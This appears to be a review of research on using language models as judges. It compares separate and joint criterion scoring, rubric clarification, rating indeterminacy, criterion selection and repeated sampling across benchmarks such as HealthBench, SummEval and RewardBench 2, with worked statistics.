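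Separate calls were significantly better than a joint call on 11 of the 13 qualities for Llama. For GPT-4o, they were better on six and worse on four. Huynh and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced confirmation bias, since a judge that gives a low score first may then score everything else low. Human graders have a similar habit, known as the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, on two sets of student essays, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Removing the effect from a judge might therefore make its scores less like people's.

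Huynh and colleagues also reduced the number of graded example essays in the instructions for the overall score from 10 to 18 down to three. GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on prompt 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on prompt 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on prompt 6. The original examples for prompts 1 and 4 included explanations of the scores, while those for prompt 6 did not, so the explanations may have helped more than the number of examples.

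Huynh and colleagues compared the separate scores with people's overall scores by ranking one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. They chose this cautious rule because the two sets of human scores covered somewhat different qualities, and they believe the rule lowered agreement. Even so, when both methods used three examples, GPT-4o's separate scores matched people's overall scores about as well as its overall score did (0.401 against 0.387 on prompt 1, 0.682 against 0.687 on prompt 4, and 0.644 for both on prompt 6).

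### Instruction following

For instruction following, the judges assessed 250 chatbot outputs, either by giving an overall score from 1 to 5 or by answering yes/no questions about the individual requirements. Three experts had rated the outputs in both ways. The table shows tau for prompts without examples.

| Judge and method | Against the same kind of human rating | Against human overall ratings |
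|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, overall score | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o, separate yes/no calls | 0.464 | 0.474 |
| GPT-4o, one joint yes/no call | 0.167 | 0.34 |
| Llama, overall score | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Llama, separate yes/no calls | 0.445 | 0.421 |
| Llama, one joint yes/no call | 0.166 | 0.183 |

Asking all the questions in one call worked badly because the judges leaned heavily toward "yes" on every question. In separate calls, their answers were distributed more like people's. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the overall score did better still because people giving an overall rating don't weight all requirements equally, as the share of "yes" answers does.

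That explanation may not apply to the figure of 0.464. The paper appears to calculate it question by question, without combining the answers. If so, even a perfect judge could not reach a tau of 1, because the human labels have only two values while the judge's probabilities have many. The highest possible tau would be √(2*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of "yes" labels, or about 0.71 when half of them are "yes". The last column is a fairer comparison because it uses the same human ratings throughout. The overall score still leads there, by 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Llama, but the paper reports no significance test for these gaps.

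Adding three graded examples raised tau for the overall score from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant. Examples made little difference to the separate yes/no calls, probably because they illustrated different questions from the one the judge had to answer.

Newer judges seem to be much better at scoring several criteria in one call. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three fast models from 2026 on nine datasets, comparing one call per criterion with a single call for the whole rubric. After correction for the number of tests, accuracy differed significantly in only 2 of 27 comparisons. Both involved essays by language learners, and the single call was about six points more accurate. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because most of the cost comes from the judge's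 written output, which grows with the number of criteria either way.

### Yes/no grading, examples and expansion

Sharma and colleagues compared three-level and yes/no grading of the criteria in ResearchRubrics. Nine experts and three LLM judges marked criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Sharma and colleagues got the yes/no grades by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

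Much of this rise probably comes from merging two levels, which removes every disagreement between them even if no verdict improves. Random guessing would also score about 0.50 with two equally common levels but only 0.33 with three. Yes/no grading discards partial credit, which lowered the best research system's score from 67.7% to 61.5% but did not change the ranking of the three systems.

The same study tested two changes to the wording of the criteria. Adding short examples in parentheses, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised macro F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points with yes/no grading and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three-level grading. Having a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples lowered macro F1 by 19 to 22 points with yes/no grading. The resulting scores, between 0.51 and 0.56, are barely better than guessing if the two verdicts are about equally common.

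Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the experts had marked the reports against the original wording, the judge was in effect applying different criteria from theirs. Other kinds of automatic rewriting do less damage but may not help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

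Adding context without changing the criterion is safer. Qian and colleagues edited answers to violate particular criteria, then asked judges to find the violations. The judges identified exactly the violated criteria 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points more often when the prompt showed which broader quality each criterion belonged to.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians to grade chatbots' answers to health questions. The criteria describe content that an answer should include or avoid. Most are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion in a separate call.

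*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid.

HealthBench's developers checked their grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its grades with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 grades on 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against their grades.

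Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly "met" cases that the judge marks as met. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose that, out of 100 criteria, a judge and a physician both mark 80 as met and 5 as not met, the judge alone marks 10 as met, and the physician alone marks 5 as met. They agree on 85% of the criteria, but F1 is 0.914 for "met" and only 0.400 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.657. On HealthBench, where 77% of the physicians' grades are "met", a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

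The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, and HealthBench concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 sampled cases and got nearly the same macro F1, 0.707. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reused part of the HealthBench data and found a small gap between its graders and the physicians. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

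The result also depends on which physicians supply the labels. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, compared GPT-5.1 with two groups of physicians. The model's macro F1 was 0.779 with one group and 0.738 with the other.

HealthBench compares GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' only on the 34 consensus criteria, not on the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of the grading. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that HealthBench's developers refined the criteria for its grader. GPT-4.1 may therefore agree less well with physicians on criteria that nobody has tested and revised in this way.

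## When do clearer criteria fail to bring a judge closer to people?

Clearer criteria can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. This can happen when a clause can be read in several ways and the new wording specifies one that people do not use, or when people would accept more than one rating. Human labels can show which reading people use, but methods that choose criteria using these labels have so far brought only small gains.

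### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested the idea that disagreement between judges shows where a rubric is unclear, so that an evaluator could repair it without collecting human labels. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored items from three datasets that already had human ratings. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. USR Topical-Chat contains conversational replies that people rated on six qualities. The third dataset was a subset of HealthBench. For each dataset, the original rubric was the guideline that came with the human ratings.

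An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR guidelines into short clauses, while HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria served as clauses unchanged. The judges applied every clause to a set of development items. The editor then rewrote up to half of the clauses for each quality, with a maximum of five, choosing those on which pairs of judges disagreed most often. It rewrote them using the items the judges had disagreed on and the reasons they had given. Where the judges had unanimously passed some items and unanimously failed others, the new clause also included these as examples. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. Scoring the remaining items under six versions of each rubric took 129,770 judge requests.

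The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% confidence intervals. Human agreement is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rank correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Judges' alpha, compared with original | Judges' alpha, compared with control | Human agreement, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
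| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with each other, and the choice of clauses explains most of the gain. The control edits had almost no effect on alpha, even though more of them came with examples (16 of 23, compared with 12 of 23). Agreement with the experts did not detectably change, though the interval is consistent with a small loss or a gain of about 0.02.

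HealthBench was a weak test, because the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria and these applied to 15% of the items. Neither the fall in human agreement on HealthBench nor the rise in alpha on USR was significant after correction for the nine comparisons. The rise in alpha was also less than 0.05, which the study had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting.

On all three datasets, human agreement was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the control clauses. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and every interval included zero. This is at most a hint that disputed clauses are riskier to edit.

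The new wording did not consistently reduce noise either. On SummEval, the share of repeated runs that gave different scores fell from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna and from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But it rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### How judges can settle on the wrong reading

Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is "coherent". This could mean that each sentence follows from the one before, or that someone who has not read the article can understand the summary. A summary that moves smoothly from sentence to sentence but never says who "he" is would meet only the first definition.

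Suppose the two readings give the same verdict on six of ten summaries and opposite verdicts on the other four. People use the second reading. Three of five judges use the first reading and two use the second, all without noise. Two judges with the same reading agree on every summary, while two with different readings agree on 60% of them. Four of the ten pairs of judges share a reading, so average agreement between judges is (4 × 100% + 6 × 60%) / 10 = 76%.

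An editor now replaces "coherent" with one of the two readings, and all five judges follow it:

| Clause | Judges with each other | Average judge with people | Majority vote with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coherent" | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| "Each sentence follows from the one before" | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| "A reader new to the story can understand it" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two edits are equally clear, and both produce perfect agreement between judges. An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts cannot tell which edit is right. It may well choose the first, since most of the judges already use it. The majority vote then agrees with people no more than before, and the average judge agrees with them less.

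*Agreement Without Alignment* offers this as a likely explanation for the SummEval result but does not check which readings the experts used. The rewriting also started from the experts' own guideline, so it could help only where the judges had misunderstood that guideline.

Some unclear clauses have only one sensible meaning, and clarifying these should be safer. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test on a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly passed the response. An editor could clarify this criterion without having to guess what people meant.

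### What combining the judges achieved

*Agreement Without Alignment* reports human agreement only for its five judges combined, using their average score for SummEval and USR and their majority verdict for HealthBench. If clarification mainly removes differences between judges, averaging may already have cancelled many of those differences. The study therefore shows that better wording did little or nothing to improve a five-judge panel's agreement with people, but a single judge's agreement might have risen or fallen more.

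The study also reports majority and mean scores under the original rubric, but it gives no result for one judge alone, so these scores do not show how much combining judges helps. On SummEval, the mean has a tau of 0.501, which is the original rubric's figure repeated. The majority score has a tau of 0.550, but only on the 974 of 1,280 ratings where at least three judges gave the same score, which are probably the easier ones. On USR, where the majority score covers 95% of the ratings, it did worse than the mean (0.679 against 0.730).

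*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares single judges with combined ones. Five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer on three rubrics. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

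| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the last two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people.

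Pooling the human ratings raises the judges' correlation with them here too. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three raters, the correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which would seem to put the judges above the human level of 0.474.

They therefore set one person aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of the angle is the correlation. Converted to correlations, the results are roughly:

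| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | Estimated limit for more judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging five judges brought them substantially closer to people on every rubric, but rewriting the disputed clauses had no detectable effect on SummEval. The two studies used different data and measures, so the comparison is rough. The gains from averaging level off, as they do for other panels with shared errors. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of similar judges would reach the human level on the last two rubrics. For hallucinations, that conclusion rests on an extrapolated difference of about 0.01. It is better supported for linguistic acceptability, where it holds even though the table compares an average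 of several judges with a single person.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast to task quality being verifiable while the other two rubrics are subjective. But they had only one verifiable rubric, and whether an answer contains invented facts should also be checkable in principle. How well the judges know each language may matter too, since the gap between their agreement with each other and their agreement with people was 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

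One of their examples suggests what judges may miss. A Hindi speaker with a cat and a dog asks whether pets can cause allergies and what everyday precautions to take. The models stress air filters and special vacuum cleaners, while people favor advice that starts with cleaning, handwashing and ventilation. A model writing a more detailed definition of "helpful" for this question could easily include the filters, and every judge would then reward them. The example is hand-picked, so it only illustrates the problem. On a separate set of community health questions, judges choosing between two answers agreed more with each other (kappa 0.445) than with people (kappa 0.128).

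### When several ratings are defensible

Clearer criteria can also fail when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, a sarcastic comment may be toxic if the reader takes it literally and harmless otherwise. Most evaluations still make each rater choose one answer, then combine the answers into a single "correct" label.

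This label discards information that matters. Suppose 35% of raters call a comment toxic and 65% do not. At least two situations would produce these figures:

| | Only "toxic" is defensible | Both are defensible | Only "not toxic" is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 35% of raters | 0% | 65% |
| Situation 2 | 5% | 60% | 35% |

In situation 2, the raters who would accept both answers choose "toxic" half the time, which adds 30 percentage points to each answer's share. The label is "not toxic" in both situations, but in the second, 65% of raters consider "toxic" a defensible answer, so a cautious moderator might want to remove the comment. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full pattern of which answers raters accept from single choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers apply.

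The label can also make a good judge score poorly. Suppose people accept both answers for a set of comments but usually choose "not toxic". A judge that also accepts both but chooses "toxic" will disagree with most of the labels, while a judge that never notices the toxic reading will match most of them. A clearer rubric that pushed the first judge toward "not toxic" would raise its measured agreement with people but make it less useful to the cautious moderator.

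Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model both for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable. When more than one answer was reasonable, the models differed widely in how they chose a single one. In rating the fluency of summaries, one model also listed a positive rating as reasonable in about 10% of the cases where it gave a negative one, while another did so in 53%.

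These differences changed which judge looked best. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight when the comparison used single labels. When the comparison allowed for several defensible ratings, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's. However, the researchers simulated which ratings people would find reasonable, under a range of assumptions, instead of asking them. The 30% therefore shows how large the effect could be, not its usual size. When few items had several defensible ratings, the best measures based on single choices worked nearly as well.

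The first recommendation is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This makes the rubric clearer without choosing an interpretation for the raters. If adding an option isn't possible, evaluators can ask people to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In the simulations, collecting these responses for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them for all items.

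### Checking criteria against human labels

When people share a reading, a few labels may be enough to identify it. For "coherent", an evaluator could pick five summaries on which the two readings lead to opposite verdicts and ask one person about each. Summaries on which the readings agree wouldn't help show which one people use. If each answer has a 0.8 probability of matching the usual human reading, the majority of the five will match it 94% of the time.

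Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use a cheaper filter that needs no human labels. It drops criteria on which judges often disagree instead of rewriting them. Each criterion gets the score

(*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of outputs assessed and *a* is the number on which all judges agreed. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 18 of 20 outputs scores 19/22, or 0.86, and passes the strictest threshold of 0.80. One with 14 of 20 scores 0.68 and fails. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

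The two kappas cover different sets of criteria, so the rise does not mean that the judges became better at applying any criterion. The second kappa leaves out the criteria that divided the judges, which could include some of the most important. A criterion's score also barely predicted its agreement with human labels (a correlation of 0.127). On two sets of financial tasks, where the "correct" labels came from language models, the correlations were 0.589 and 0.558. The filter therefore seems much better at finding criteria on which models agree with each other than criteria on which they agree with people. It also left the judges too lenient. They marked 56% to 63% of cases as positive, while people marked 47%.

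*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels to select criteria. A language model first compares 1,000 pairs of answers, lists qualities on which the answers differ, and merges these into about 20 criteria. Some of these criteria describe differences between the answers but don't predict which one people prefer. For example, many pairs may differ in length, but people may prefer the longer answer only half the time. *PReMISE* keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs it applies to. This selection raised accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges, four datasets and two prompt formats.

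Most of that gain came from undoing harm that the unselected criteria had caused. The table shows accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 when it read all the criteria and gave one verdict:

| Dataset | No criteria | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 63.0% | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.3% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Arena-Expert | 56.9% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 82.0% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
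| **Average** | **67.8%** | **65.2%** | **68.6%** |

The selected criteria added 0.8 points on average over using no criteria, with a margin of error of 1.4 to 1.8 points on each dataset. Kimi K2.5 gained 0.2 points, and the smaller Qwen3-32B did better without any criteria. Selection helped most on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, although the paper treats all four datasets as human preferences. On the other three, selection added 1.0 to 1.8 points. Every verdict was already a majority of five samples, so these gains are in addition to any from repeated sampling.

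Selecting criteria by preference labels raised accuracy but lowered the judges' agreement with each other (alpha) from 0.531 to 0.499, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement would have rejected the better criteria. Roy and colleagues also rewrote criteria to stop answers from earning high scores by exploiting the wording. Deliberately deceptive answers then succeeded 36.0% of the time, down from 46.4%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 65%.

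Researchers can also train a judge on human ratings or show it rated examples. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human ratings of answers to community health questions, which raised the models' average correlation with people from 0.081 to about 0.13. One of the models, Sarvam-M, reached 0.184 when it was also shown example answers with human ratings while judging. This was the highest correlation of any judge on the dataset, but it was still weak.

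## Which helps more when both are tested on the same items?

Two studies tested repeated sampling and richer criteria on the same items, separately and together, and found opposite results about which helps more. On a benchmark with a detailed rubric for every question, the rubrics improved GPT-4o's agreement with people about seven times as much as averaging five samples did. On another benchmark, averaging eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy about three times as much as adding a one-sentence criterion did, but much of the gain from averaging may come from counting ties as errors. In both studies, combining the two methods gave roughly the sum of their separate gains.

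### A rubric for every question

*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) has 765 questions covering 77 tasks, from mathematical proofs to travel planning. Each question has a reference answer and its own rubric describing what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote about half of the questions by hand. GPT-4 drafted the rest from those examples, and the researchers checked its drafts. The rubrics are very specific. In one, the score depends on whether a solution substitutes variables several times to reduce the value 560.

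*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score answers to these questions. Each judge wrote feedback and then a score, five times per answer at temperature 1. It also scored each answer once with greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores.

| Prompt includes | GPT-4o, one greedy answer | GPT-4o, mean of five | Llama, one greedy answer | Llama, mean of five |
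|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither criteria nor reference answer | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.273 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.524 | 0.555 |
| Criteria | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.551 | 0.581 |
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.593 | 0.641 |

Compared with the plain prompt, adding criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.148 and repeated sampling raised it by 0.021. Using both raised it by 0.172, almost exactly the sum of the two gains. Llama's correlation rose by 0.278 with criteria, 0.073 with sampling and 0.308 with both, so its two gains overlapped a little.

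The criteria made less difference when the judge already had a reference answer, adding 0.064 for GPT-4o and 0.069 for Llama, while sampling added 0.020 and 0.031. A reference answer and a rubric probably give the judge some of the same information, since both show what a top answer contains.

Yamauchi and colleagues' plain prompt replaced the rubric with the generic MT-Bench instructions, which tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The experiment therefore shows the value of using a rubric written for the particular question instead of a generic list of criteria. Much of the rubric may have been unnecessary, because the judges agreed with people about as well when the prompt described only scores 1 and 5 as when it described all five scores.

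The mean score correlated more strongly with human scores than the majority vote, the median or the greedy answer did in all 12 combinations of judge and prompt, including four in which GPT-4o gave a score without feedback. Its correlation was 0.007 to 0.049 higher than the majority vote's. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the mean's advantage to the fact that it can fall between whole numbers.

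### Why more samples could not catch up

GPT-4o was already very consistent, so sampling had little noise to remove. With the plain prompt, Krippendorff's alpha between its five runs was 0.896, and adding criteria raised it only to 0.921. When the prompt already had a reference answer, alpha was 0.909 without criteria and 0.908 with them. The criteria brought GPT-4o's judgments much closer to people's but barely changed its consistency, so they must have reduced mainly systematic error.

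A standard formula from test theory shows how much sampling could have achieved. If two runs of a judge have correlation *r* with each other, averaging *k* runs multiplies the judge's correlation with people by

√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

If we take GPT-4o's alpha of 0.896 as *r*, five samples should multiply the correlation by 1.044. That would raise the greedy answer's correlation from 0.466 to 0.487, which is what Yamauchi and colleagues measured. As *k* grows, the factor approaches 1/√*r*, or 1.056, so even unlimited samples would raise the correlation only to about 0.49, compared with 0.614 for a single answer with criteria.

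The formula fits Llama less well. It predicts 0.304 for the mean of five answers, but the measured value was 0.346, perhaps because Llama's greedy answers were worse than its typical random ones. Even when calculated from 0.346, the limit is about 0.36, far below the 0.551 that Llama reached with criteria and one greedy answer.

Criteria reduced noise when GPT-4o gave a score without writing feedback first, raising alpha from 0.833 with the plain prompt to 0.910. Sampling helped more when the judge was less consistent. With a reference answer but no criteria or feedback, alpha was 0.818, and averaging five scores raised the correlation with people from 0.507 to 0.570. With both criteria and a reference answer, GPT-4o did about as well without feedback as with it (0.664 against 0.666), so an evaluator with a good rubric could skip the written feedback.

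Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to act as a judge. On BiGGen Bench, its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.471 with one sample to 0.502 with a majority vote of three, then only to 0.503 with five. Rubrics written for each question gave higher correlations than generic criteria. A version of Prometheus 2 using these rubrics did better than GPT-4 Turbo using generic criteria, but that version had been trained on GPT-4's verdicts for the same questions, so its training had already included these rubrics.

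How much criteria help also depends on how people produced the scores. As *SPRI* (2025) explains, BiGGen Bench's human raters used the same rubrics that the judge sees. The rubric therefore gives the judge the raters' standard, which is missing from the generic prompt. This is a realistic test for an evaluator who wants to apply an agreed standard to many answers. It is less informative about users who judge answers by their own preferences, because they follow no rubric.

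### One sentence compared with eight samples

RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge can find the one good answer among four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, determined the good answer differently in each category:

- **Factuality:** two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- **Precise instruction following:** a program checked rules such as "Answer without the letter u".
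- **Math:** the researchers used the most common answer among model outputs as a first guess, then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applied rubrics on when to refuse, and the researchers checked the results.
- **Focus:** the bad answers respond to a slightly altered version of the question.

Accuracy on this benchmark is therefore agreement with the benchmark's definition of a good answer. It does not directly measure agreement with people's preferences.

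*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on 1,753 items from these five categories. The judge saw one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and scored the answer from 1 to 10. The answer with the highest mean score won. All runs used temperature 1 with reasoning mode off.

Lail's baseline prompt lists the same six generic qualities as the plain prompt in Yamauchi and colleagues' study. The richer prompt adds one of five sentences, depending on the item's category. The one for math tells the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. Lail finalized the sentences before running any experiments, so the results did not influence their wording.

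| Method | Accuracy | Cost compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One sample with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Mean of eight samples | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Mean of eight samples with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

The 95% margins of error are about two points in each case. The criterion alone added 3.0 points and sampling alone added 9.8. Together they added 11.9, slightly less than the sum. The overall accuracy gives every item equal weight, while Malik and colleagues give every category equal weight. Weighting Lail's categories equally gives 65.8% with neither method, 69.2% with the criterion, 76.0% with sampling and 78.6% with both, so the ranking stays the same.

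Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once and then for each output. These figures imply that the output accounts for about 57% of the cost of a single call. Three samples would therefore cost about 2.1 times the baseline. They gave 6.7 of the 9.8 points that eight samples gave:

| Judge | One sample | Two | Three | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
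| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

### How much of the gain comes from ties

A judge that scores answers in whole numbers often gives two of them the same score. Lail counts an item as correct only if the good answer is alone in first place, so every tie is an error. Averaging eight samples produces fractions, which makes ties much rarer. The number of ties fell from 353 to 77. If these were all ties for first place, the items divide as follows:

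| Result | One sample | Mean of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer alone in first place | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Bad answer alone in first place | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Sampling removed ties on about 16% of items. The share of items where the judge picked the correct winner rose by 9.8 points, and the share where it picked the wrong one rose by 6.1. On net, about three in five of the resolved ties went to the correct winner. That is better than random choice, which would also have got some of them right.

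If every tie were between one good answer and one bad one, and a coin toss settled it, accuracy would be about 81.9% with one sample and 83.7% with eight, so sampling would add only 1.8 points. These figures are calculated from Lail's tie counts and are not results from the paper. Both accuracies are upper bounds, because some ties were probably between three or four answers, or only between bad ones, and a random choice would then succeed less often. If a random choice picked the good answer in a third of ties, sampling would add about 4.5 points.

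Lail describes the baseline as matching the benchmark's standard protocol, but Malik and colleagues treat ties differently. When judges give scores, Malik and colleagues award half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. They noticed that language models often give equal scores to several answers to the same question. They also tried showing the judge all four answers at once and asking for the best, which avoids ties.

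Two other results suggest that breaking ties was important. The second sample raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.6 points, more than half of the gain from eight samples. Even at temperature 0, eight samples raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail attributes the variation at temperature 0 to rounding differences on the servers. Such small variations would be enough to separate tied answers, even if they carried little new information about quality.

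Whether a tie should count as an error depends on how the evaluator uses the result. If the evaluator must choose an answer anyway, it makes sense to give a tie partial credit. If a person reviews the ties, a single sample has an advantage that the accuracy figure does not reflect, because it named the wrong winner on only 7.9% of items, compared with 14.0% for eight samples. However, the person would have to review far more items.

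When the judge gives eight samples, few ties remain, so the tie rule has less effect on the criterion's measured value. The criterion then adds 2.1 points. Under the most generous treatment of ties, this is about the same as the 1.8 points from sampling, so Lail's results do not firmly establish that sampling helps more.

### Smaller models and harder cases

Eight samples from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% accuracy at 1.2 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 sample. Adding the criterion raised accuracy to 81.5%, which matched eight GPT-5.4 samples without the criterion at about a quarter of their cost. Both setups use eight samples, so the treatment of ties should not strongly favor either.

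Comparing many samples from a small model with one sample from a large one is harder. Lail reports that eight samples from GPT-5.4 nano nearly match one from GPT-5.4 (71.4% against 71.7%) at 0.4 times the cost. But the single GPT-5.4 sample gets no credit for its ties, while averaging removes many of nano's. With partial credit for ties, GPT-5.4 could score up to 81.9%, which would put it well ahead of nano and possibly ahead of mini. The two also have different strengths despite their similar totals. On factuality, nano with eight samples scored 67.9%, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5.4 with one.

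Lail also tried to save money by having GPT-5.4 mini score each answer eight times and using the larger GPT-5.4 only when those scores varied widely, a sign of uncertainty. This worked poorly because sending only some answers to the larger model rarely changed which of the four answers won.

The spread predicted errors poorly, and its correlation with correct verdicts was only −0.13. It measures noise, so it cannot identify an answer that mini misjudges in the same way every time. One mini sample chose the same winner as eight GPT-5.4 samples on 65.1% of items. Using eight mini samples raised this to 78.7%, but the two models still disagreed on about a fifth of items.

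Another version used mini's spread to decide how many times to call GPT-5.4 on each answer, averaging at most two calls. Its accuracy was 74.9% on a held-out set of about 343 items, at 1.6 times the baseline cost. On the full set, eight mini samples reached 79.2% and cost less, while calling GPT-5.4 twice on every answer reached 77.3% and would cost about the same. The margin of error on the held-out set is nearly five points, so the differences are uncertain, but the more complicated method showed no benefit.

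The method may have done poorly because it used mini's eight scores only to decide how many times GPT-5.4 scored each answer, then chose the winner from GPT-5.4's scores alone. Answers whose mini scores varied little also got only one GPT-5.4 score, always a whole number, so they could easily tie.

Lail then blended the two models' scores, giving GPT-5.4 more weight when mini's scores varied more. Accuracy was 83.2% on the data used to tune the weights but 80.2% on held-out items, probably because the weights were fitted to chance patterns in the tuning data. Eight GPT-5.4 samples reached 81.5% on the full set.

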